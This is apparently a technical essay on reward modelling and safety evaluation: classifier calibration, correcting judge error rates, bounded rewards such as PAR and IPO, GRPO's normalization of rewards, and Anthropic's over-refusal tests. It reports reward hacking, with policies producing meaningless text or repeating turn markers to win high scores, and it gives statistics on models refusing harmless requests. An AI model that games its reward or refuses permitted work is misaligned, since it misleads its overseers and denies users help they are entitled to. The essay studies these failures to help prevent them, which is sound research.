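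*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the answers it has seen. That approximation may no longer be the best one after the policy changes, even with unlimited training data.

Calibration varies with the model that wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues split answers to adversarial prompts by the ten models that wrote them. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. WildGuard was trained on data from a more varied set of models, and its ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Some of this variation is probably noise, because splitting one dataset ten ways leaves fewer answers in each part.

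Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked calibration during training. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers from four other models, then left it unchanged for 100 training steps. On the full set of problems, the average reward from FuturixAI's judge stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout. This is evidence that calibration can remain stable over a short training run. In a second run, on hard problems, the same judge gave an average reward of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. The reward was now too high instead of too low, so a correction based on the first run would have increased the error.

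Corrections fitted on one task can also make probabilities less accurate on another. In Afrin and Shihab's main test of 448 transfers between tasks, Platt scaling fitted on the original task worsened the Brier score in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the new task. Each test used only 24 items, so single results are noisy, but the averages favour collecting labels from the task where the evaluator will use the scores.

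No method can guarantee calibration without such labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two possible targets that have identical scores and answers, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. An evaluator without labels has to choose the same probability for both, so that probability will be at least 25 percentage points off for one of them.

### Why raw log-odds don't solve the problem

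If policies are compared by mean log-odds instead of mean probability, a single temperature can't change their order, because it divides every mean by the same number. But differences between log-odds near the top may have little to do with quality.

If the classifier is calibrated, about 9 in 10,000 answers with log-odds of 7 are harmful, compared with about 1 in 10,000 with log-odds of 9. To check this, people would have to label tens of thousands of answers at each level. Ordinary calibration tests are much too small, so the difference between 7 and 9 usually has no support beyond the classifier's training, which keeps rewarding larger log-odds even after the label is clear.

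Wording can produce a gap of that size. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-Guard a prompt containing only a space, it gave a 75.5% probability of "safe". When the prompt contained only the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%, a drop of 2.6 in log-odds.

In another test, they left the model's answer blank and changed only the user's prompt. Llama-Guard3 gave the blank answers an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones, a difference of 2.2 in log-odds. Both tests used unusual inputs that scored in the middle of the scale, so they don't measure the effect of wording near the top. But they show that a score can shift by two log-odds units without any change in the quality of the answer.

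The same score difference can also mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a reward model and found that the relationship between an answer's score and its rank varied by prompt. A one-unit gain might move an answer past most of the others on one prompt but past only a few on another.

### The detoxification experiments of 2021

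*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an early study of toxic language, shows what can happen as a classifier's score approaches its limit. The researchers used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier developed to moderate online comments. Its score is the probability that a text is toxic, so a score of 0.7 means greater certainty than 0.5 that the text is toxic, not worse toxicity.

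The researchers at DeepMind tried three ways to reduce toxicity. The first removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data, keeping as little as 22% of it. The second sampled up to four continuations of each prompt and used a separate classifier to choose one. The third, called PPLM, steered the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generated text.

For each prompt, Welbl and colleagues generated 25 continuations and checked whether any scored above 0.5. Combining the strictest data filter with output filtering reduced the share of prompts with at least one such continuation from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for non-toxic ones. Adding PPLM left both shares unchanged, although the average of each prompt's highest score still fell slightly. This is a floor effect because lower scores are better here.

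The researchers then took 300 continuations from each setting, with extra ones from the high-scoring range, and had at least three of 49 raters rate each one. The ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, and the average ratings largely followed the classifier's averages. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. With all three methods combined, only three continuations in the sample scored that high, so there is little evidence for that setting.

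As toxic texts became rarer, false alarms would make up a growing share of high scores even if the classifier got no worse. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. About 90% of its flags are correct when 10% of texts are toxic, but only 29% are correct when 0.5% of texts are toxic. Further reductions in flags might then come mostly from avoiding harmless words that trigger the classifier.

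Welbl and colleagues found signs of this. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of flagged texts from the original model and 30.2% of flagged texts from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

The strictest data filter also caused losses that the toxicity score did not measure. It made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, roughly to the level of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Coverage fell more for text about female actors than about male actors, more for text about marginalized ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

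The classifier also exaggerated a difference between dialects. After filtering, 22% of prompts in African-American English led to at least one flagged continuation, compared with 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for continuations of the African-American English prompts and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for continuations of the White-aligned English prompts.

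### Correcting the rate of flagged answers

When a classifier only flags answers as harmful or harmless, an evaluator can correct for its errors with human labels. The evaluator needs two error rates for each policy. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true harmful rate is $\theta$, the expected share of flagged answers is

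$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical researchers have used since 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM judges. The formula requires sensitivity to exceed the false-positive rate.

Suppose the classifier flags 2.0% of policy C's answers and 1.5% of policy D's, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% and a sensitivity of 80% for both. The corrected harmful rates are

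$$\frac{0.020-0.012}{0.80-0.012} \approx 1.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.015-0.012}{0.80-0.012} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The raw rates suggest D gives a quarter fewer harmful answers than C. After correction, D gives fewer than half as many as C, but the corrected comparison depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate for C | False-positive rate for D | Corrected rate for C | Corrected rate for D |
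|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If both policies have the same false-positive rate, misestimating it changes the ratio between their harmful rates but not which is higher. If their false-positive rates differ by half a percentage point, one policy's advantage can disappear, and a slightly larger difference reverses it. Such a difference is plausible when one method teaches a policy to use words that trigger the classifier.

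Ruling this out takes many labeled answers. If the classifier wrongly flags 12 of 1,000 harmless answers, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.7% to 2.1%. That range includes 2.0%, so all of C's flags could be false alarms. Reducing the margin of error to ±0.1 percentage points would take about 45,500 harmless answers.

### How to spend the human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval for the corrected rate. In the notation used here, and before small-sample adjustments, its variance is

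$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the classifier has checked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people have labelled. When few answers are harmful, the middle term usually dominates. If the classifier checks 10,000 of C's answers and people label a separate random sample of 1,000, uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for about three-quarters of the variance.

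Lee and colleagues also show that, with the same number of human labels, counting the harmful answers people find can be more precise than correcting the classifier's flags. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, using the human labels alone was more precise for all seven LLM judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, one judge did well enough to make the correction worthwhile.

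For policy C, a better plan is to have people read the answers the classifier flags. The table compares approximate 95% margins of error for three ways to use 1,000 human labels after the classifier has checked 10,000 answers.

| What people label | Margin around C's rate of 1.0% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random answers, to correct the classifier's flags | ±1.0 percentage points |
| 1,000 random answers, ignoring the classifier | ±0.6 percentage points |
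| All 200 flagged answers and 800 random unflagged ones | ±0.4 percentage points |

Reading every flagged answer removes the false positives. About 81 of C's 200 flags and 30 of D's 150 would be harmful. The sample of unflagged answers is still necessary, because one policy may produce more harmful answers that the classifier misses. The estimate of missed answers is rough, since 800 unflagged answers from C would contain only about two harmful ones.

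The labels should come from every policy under comparison. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when policies differ in how often they give harmful answers, but it assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same for every policy. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the correction when error rates differed. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the results from two LLM judges put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. On mathematics questions, where Gemma led by 0.3 points, the same correction put it 8.9 and 5.7 points behind.

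Estimating separate error rates removed much of this bias but left wide intervals. For biology, the interval with one judge ran from 63 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judges were especially poor at grading Gemma's biology answers, so their sensitivity was only slightly above their false-positive rate. Dividing by that small difference magnified every error. Policies C and D don't have this problem, because sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by 0.79.

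Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the average human label and adjusts it using the judge's scores on the unlabelled answers. It put Gemma ahead in biology with both judges, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the detoxification study, agreement between raters was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the corrected harmful rate is 0.4%, a few doubtful labels can change it substantially. Several people should therefore label each disputed answer without knowing which policy produced it.

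## Deciding whether to cap the reward used in training

Human labels can correct a classifier's scores after training, but the policy learns from the uncorrected scores during training. Errors do more damage at that stage because the policy learns to produce high-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake. A cap limits the reward for such answers, but it also introduces a ceiling during training, which can erase the differences in reward that the policy learns from.

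### How large errors mislead training

A typical reward model has no maximum output, so one mistaken score can be very large. Suppose a meaningless answer mistakenly gets a reward of 1,000, and the reference policy gives that answer once in a million attempts. A trained policy that gives it once in a hundred attempts gains about 10 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy rises by only 0.08 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is 0.008. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the gain would be at most 0.01, about the same size as the penalty.

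Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting such errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma2-2B, a small language model trained with PPO. One policy, asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, strung together technical words with almost no meaning. Another, asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing any prices.

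### Reward ceilings, KL penalties and sigmoid rewards

Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off gradually. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the reward of a reference policy's answer from the reward of the new answer and applies the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

PAR's reward is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the new answer beats a reference answer. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference answers, though using one worked about as well. The reward is near 0.5 when training starts, where the slope of the sigmoid curve is 0.25. Once the new answer's score is 5 points above the reference answer's, the slope is only 0.007, so raising the score further adds little reward.

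The researchers tested the first principle by varying the KL coefficient and, separately, capping the raw reward at fixed values. With a cap of 5, for example, every answer that scored above 5 received a reward of 5. Lowering the cap had much the same effect as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The reward model's scores ended lower, but an LLM judge preferred the policy's answers more often.

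They then compared PAR with other ways of transforming the reward. The table gives win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after one pass through the training prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in PPO | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | None | 0.1% |
| Standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.03% |
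| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | Limits that move with the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Maximum only | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits could rise along with the rewards, so the policy could always gain by pushing scores higher. A cap has to stay fixed relative to something the policy can't change, such as the reference policy's answers.

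The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit of PAR. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.005, and their own test showed that a larger one reduces reward hacking. They also scored every method after the same amount of training, by which time the raw-reward policy had collapsed. When they compared each method's best checkpoint instead, PAR had only a limited advantage. Its main benefit was that training could be stopped at any point over a longer period and still produce a good policy.

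The results also varied by model and training method. On a second dataset, PPO with the raw reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base neither collapsed, and with GRPO the raw reward did slightly better, with a win rate of about 84% against 81% for PAR. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps PPO mainly by steadying its critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. They also prove an upper limit on the variance the critic faces, but with their settings that limit is a million, which is far too loose to explain the result.

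The reward model's preference scores tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. This helps in deciding where the reward curve should flatten. An evaluator with human labels can look for where the relationship weakens in another reward model. Below that point, the reward should rise steeply enough to distinguish answers, because differences in score still predict quality.

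### Log-sigmoid rewards and IPO

The log-sigmoid reward in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. It is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good, judged relative to a reference value:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference value is needed because preference data determine only the differences between rewards, while the result of a nonlinear transformation also depends on their absolute level.

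The log-sigmoid has a maximum of 0 and no minimum. When an answer scores 4 below the reference, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.98, compared with 0.018 for PAR's sigmoid, so it rewards improvements to very bad answers much more. When an answer scores 4 above the reference, both slopes are about 0.018.

Capping the reward also helps when a policy is trained for two goals. Suppose one answer scores 8 above its reference on helpfulness but 3 below on harmlessness, while another scores 2 above on both. The first answer has the higher total raw reward, 5 against 4. With log-sigmoid rewards, the second has the higher total, −0.25 against −3.05, because extra helpfulness can no longer make up for the harm.

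Azar and colleagues had already proposed a bounded objective in 2023, called identity preference optimization (IPO). In the notation of *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer $y$ to an answer $y'$ from a fixed policy $\mu$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term can't exceed 1. DPO in effect replaces the probability with its log-odds, which have no maximum. If $\mu$ is the reference policy, the reward is the average probability of beating a reference answer, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it. PAR estimates the same kind of quantity with a reward model.

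Like DPO, IPO can train directly on preference pairs. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two answers. IPO's loss is zero when the gap reaches $1/(2\tau)$ and rises again beyond it. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, where the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is about 148 times what it was under the reference policy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm its KL penalty, and that IPO's bounded preferences prevent this. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted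 and IPO could avoid it.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO, which trains toward a fixed target, can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. With $\tau = 0.1$, this happens if the reference policy makes the rejected answer more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. With $\tau = 1$, a ratio above 1.65 is enough. IPO also sets the same target for every labelled pair, so it wouldn't have distinguished the near-ties in the film-review data from the clear wins.

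### How GRPO enlarges tiny differences

A group of identical rewards teaches the policy nothing under GRPO, but nearly identical rewards can be worse, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Take four answers with rewards of 0.996, 0.997, 0.998 and 0.999. Their mean is 0.9975 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so the first answer's training signal, called its advantage, is

$$\frac{0.996 - 0.9975}{0.00112} \approx -1.34.$$

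The other three advantages are −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would produce the same four numbers. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.000001 barely changes the advantages here, but a constant of 0.01 would shrink them to about a tenth of their size.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates the advantages for a group of eight answers, seven with equal rewards and one with a slightly higher reward. The higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference in reward. The advantages would be the same if the higher-scoring answer were the only correct one in the group.

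If the differences are noise, training therefore pushes the policy toward some answers and away from others at full strength for no good reason. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. A hundredfold drop in variance raises this minimum a hundredfold, and reversing the increase would take a hundred times as many answers per prompt.

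Random noise partly averages out because it points in different directions on different prompts, but a classifier's consistent biases don't. If a stock phrase reliably raises the classifier's score from 0.997 to 0.998, GRPO will reward that phrase across many groups.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. Without the division, the advantages in the example would range from −0.0015 to 0.0015. Dropping groups in which every answer passes would remove exact ties, but it would not remove this group, because its rewards differ slightly. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch. If that were 0.3, the largest advantage would be 0.005.

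*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards, where any difference within a group is real. Whether to divide matters most for capped rewards, which have many values squeezed close to the maximum.

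### Low reward variance and slow learning

Leaving out the division prevents the noise from growing, but the real differences stay small too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the consequences. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards among the answers that a policy gives to a prompt. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum is proportional to

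$$(\text{average reward variance at the start})^{-1/3},$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long. This holds however accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

The theorem shows how much PAR's sigmoid can slow training. Suppose a policy's answers have the same small spread in raw reward whether their average lead over the reference is 0 or 5. The sigmoid's slope is about 38 times smaller at 5 than at 0, so the reward variance is about 1,400 times smaller. The minimum time for a run that starts at 5 is therefore about 11 times as long.

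The researchers tested the idea with Pythia-2.8B, using one strong reward model as the true reward. They squeezed its scores together without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.111. They also trained five ordinary reward models. One of these correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers but had a variance of 0.630.

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, however, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them.

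After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Multiplying every reward by a constant raises the variance but also enlarges the noise, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it didn't change the pattern. Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy. A reward that separates a weak policy's answers well may give nearly all of a strong policy's answers the same score.

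### The 8B and 1.7B judges

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect the choice of reward. The researchers used GRPO to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, changing only the LLM judge that supplied the reward. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge estimated whether an answer met each criterion, and the weighted results formed the reward.

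Most of the judges were probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal state rather than a written verdict. The researchers first measured how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o's labels on fixed answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. After training the policies, they used GPT-4o to score each one on 100 new questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

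| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Standard deviation within groups | Groups with every reward above 0.95 | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 12.5% | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 12.5% | 0.594 |

The 8B probe was slightly more accurate on fixed answers, but it trained a clearly worse policy. The policy's average reward from the probe had reached 1.000 by the checkpoint used for comparison, but GPT-4o scored it much lower, which suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy the probe without meeting the criteria. One of its answers repeated the marker that introduces an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave that answer zero. GRPO was also dividing by a standard deviation within groups of only 0.0005, so even tiny irregularities in the probe's scores could dominate the updates.

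Xie and colleagues offer saturation only as a possible explanation. Their saturation figures come from eight groups of four answers per judge, all sampled at the same checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether saturation caused the poor result or followed from it. The judge that wrote verdicts had the widest spread within groups but finished behind the 1.7B probe, so spread alone doesn't make a good reward. The practical lesson is to measure a judge on the policy's own answers during training, because its accuracy on fixed answers didn't reveal the problem.

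### Learning from prompts the policy already passes

A pass-or-fail reward saturates too, because the policy eventually passes the easier prompts every time. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether such prompts are still useful. They selected 4,300 mathematics problems on which all eight sampled answers were correct, then trained two Qwen3 models on only those problems. The table gives the average score on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

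| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| More random sampling | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Adding a reward model's score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Adding three imaginary answers with zero reward | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Adding correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Adding wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |

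Standard GRPO still helped a little. One reason may be that a policy can pass a problem eight times without solving it reliably. With a 90% chance of passing each attempt, it would pass all eight 43% of the time, so some of these problems would still have produced failures during training.

The best method asked the policy to write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. The other methods show that a spread of rewards isn't enough by itself. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also creates a failure, but it teaches the policy to avoid sound reasoning. Adding imaginary answers to a group gives every real answer the same positive advantage, so the policy doesn't learn which real answers are better. On the 4B model, adding eight imaginary answers instead of three made that advantage about 1.7 times as large, but the average score fell from 35.9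 to 32.4.

Deliberate failures still helped when only 40% of the training problems were saturated, raising the 4B model's average from 38.0 to 39.8. The gain was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.0 to 25.6. Yang and colleagues did not test the equivalent for safety training, which would be having the policy write harmful answers to requests it always refuses.

### Giving more weight to unsaturated criteria

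When a rubric supplies the reward, some criteria usually saturate before others. A policy may soon write fluently on every prompt while still failing to follow a specific instruction. If the criteria have fixed weights, small differences in fluency can outweigh a missed instruction. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights during training to prevent this.

Their method first estimates how saturated each criterion is within a group of answers. The estimate $P_k$ is the average score on criterion $k$, divided by the maximum score, with somewhat more weight on the answers that have the highest overall rewards. The method then changes the criterion's original weight $w_k$ to

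$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$, set to 2 in the main experiments, controls the strength of the shift. Finally, it rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to fluency and to staying in a requested role, with saturation of 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.25, so staying in role gets 96% of the weight. Under equal weights, an answer that scores 10 for fluency and 4.5 for role beats one that scores 8 and 5.5, but it loses under the new weights.

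Across three models and six benchmarks, Focal Reward averaged between 1.4 and 2.5 points higher than the best fixed-weight method. For Qwen2.5-7B on general tasks, the average score on initially hard criteria rose from 5.24 with fixed weights to 5.71, while the score on easy criteria stayed at about 9.5. The gain depended on continuing to update the weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated the new weights once and froze them, the average on four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal weights.

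Focal Reward can't help if every criterion has saturated equally, because rescaling then restores the original weights. It also measures headroom from the top of the scale, which may be higher than any answer can reach. If a judge never gives more than 6 out of 10 on some criterion, the method will keep shifting weight towards it even after the policy has reached that practical maximum. If a judge's ratings instead cluster at the top of the scale, a criterion may look finished when the policy could still improve on it.

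### Choosing the training reward and the evaluation score separately

Policies trained on a capped reward can still be evaluated on other measures. Fu and colleagues trained on PAR's bounded reward but tracked the raw reward and the win rate assigned by a separate judge. These measures are useful because a sigmoid reward levels off by design, so two policies that both score 0.99 may still differ.

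The two policies may also be equally good. Once nearly every answer earns the maximum score, further improvement raises the reward little or not at all, so methods trained on it may stop at similar quality. Testing the policies on harder prompts or with a finer scale would then also show a tie. But the tie would apply only to training with this reward, and one method might do better when trained with a reward whose scores stayed below the maximum.

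A cap affects methods differently, even when they share a reward model. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so applying a sigmoid to the final score leaves its choices unchanged, while a hard ceiling gives the best answers the same score. DPO on existing preference pairs doesn't use the capped reward. PPO learns from the smaller differences the cap leaves between high scores, while GRPO enlarges those differences when it normalizes rewards within each group. If PPO and GRPO perform equally well but best-of-N does better, the cap may be responsible.

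Training records can help show whether reward saturation limited a method. For each method, they should include the standard deviation of rewards within groups and the share of groups in which every reward is near the maximum. If rewards saturated well before training ended, the researchers can continue each run from its last checkpoint with harder prompts or an uncapped reward, while watching for reward hacking. If one method then gains a lead on an independent test, the saturated reward was probably limiting it.

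## Replacing saturated safety tests with harder prompts

When policies tie near the top of a test, harder prompts can separate them. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote new safety tests after their models scored near the maximum on the old ones. Each company also ran some of the same models on both the old and new prompts, which shows the effect of the change.

The results show how tests behave near a ceiling, but they can't show which training method is better because these models also differ in size, training data and much else.

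### Anthropic's baseline and harder prompts

Developers publish a system card, a report on abilities and safety, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a baseline test of 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 sensitive topics, run in seven languages. Some prompts are harmful requests, which Anthropic scores by the harmless response rate. Others are harmless requests that touch on a sensitive topic, which it scores by the over-refusal rate (the share that the model refuses).

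By February 2026, recent Claude models were close to perfect on both scores. Anthropic kept the baseline to catch regressions, since scores near the maximum can still drop if a model gets worse. Early in training, Opus 4.6 refused too many harmless prompts. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it in later training.

To detect smaller differences, Anthropic generated new prompts automatically and rewrote them in several styles, making harmful requests less explicit and giving harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting. The new set had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts on each of 14 topics, or 140,000 in total. All were in English, and none covered high-yield explosives, a topic Anthropic had only just added to the baseline.

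### A reversal in over-refusal

The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused, so lower is better.

| Model | Baseline, seven languages | Baseline, English only | Harder set, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |

On the harder set, Sonnet 4.5 went from the best model to the worst, with an over-refusal rate roughly 200 times that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 improved on its baseline score because the harder set was in English and left out explosives, a topic on which the model was more cautious.

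Language accounts for part of Opus 4.6's improvement, since the model's baseline refusal rate falls from 0.68% to 0.37% when only English prompts are counted. But it can't explain the reversal in the rankings. Sonnet and Haiku also refused less in English, so their increase on the harder set is larger when measured from the English baseline. Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6 on the English baseline and worse on the harder set, so every pair of models with different English baseline rates changed places.

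The missing topic, explosives, is harder to rule out as an explanation because Anthropic's tables break the baseline results down by language, not by topic. If explosives made up a fifteenth of the harmless prompts, Sonnet's refusal rate on the other 14 topics was at most about 0.043%, so leaving out explosives can't explain a rise to 8.50%. Under the same assumption, leaving them out could explain Opus 4.6's whole fall from 0.37% to 0.04% if the model refused about 5% of the explosives prompts. In that case, on the topics that both tests cover, the two models had about the same refusal rate in the baseline test and differed only on the harder set.

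The harder prompts tested how a model reacts to a long justification, which the baseline hardly tested. If they had required more of the same skill, they would probably have widened the gaps between models without changing the order. In one example, a user describes a medical placement at length before asking which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a possible attempt to look legitimate and declined, while Opus 4.6 answered the question. Sonnet refused 11.69% of the harder prompts in its default mode but 5.32% when it reasoned at length first. On the baseline, the two rates were almost the same (0.10% and 0.07%).

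Which model refuses less in practice therefore depends on how people write. If a share $w$ of harmless requests resembles the harder set and the rest resemble the English baseline, the two models' over-refusal rates are equal when

$$0.04(1-w) + 8.50w = 0.37(1-w) + 0.04w,$$

which gives $w \approx 3.8\%$. Above that share Opus 4.6 refuses less overall, and below it Sonnet 4.5 does. An evaluator can estimate $w$ from a sample of real conversations, but neither test set supplies it.

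A low over-refusal rate can also come from answering too readily. Anthropic's staff reviewed about 700 exchanges in which the right response was debatable. Opus 4.6 was more cautious than Opus 4.5 when the wording hinted at bad intent, but it tended to take technical questions at face value and ask less about their purpose. That habit can only improve the over-refusal rate, so harmful requests are needed to test whether it also leads the model to answer when it should refuse.

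### Harmful requests that were hardly harder

On the harmful requests, the new prompts made little difference. The table gives harmless response rates, so higher is better.

| Model | Baseline, seven languages | Baseline, English only | Harder set, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |
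| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |

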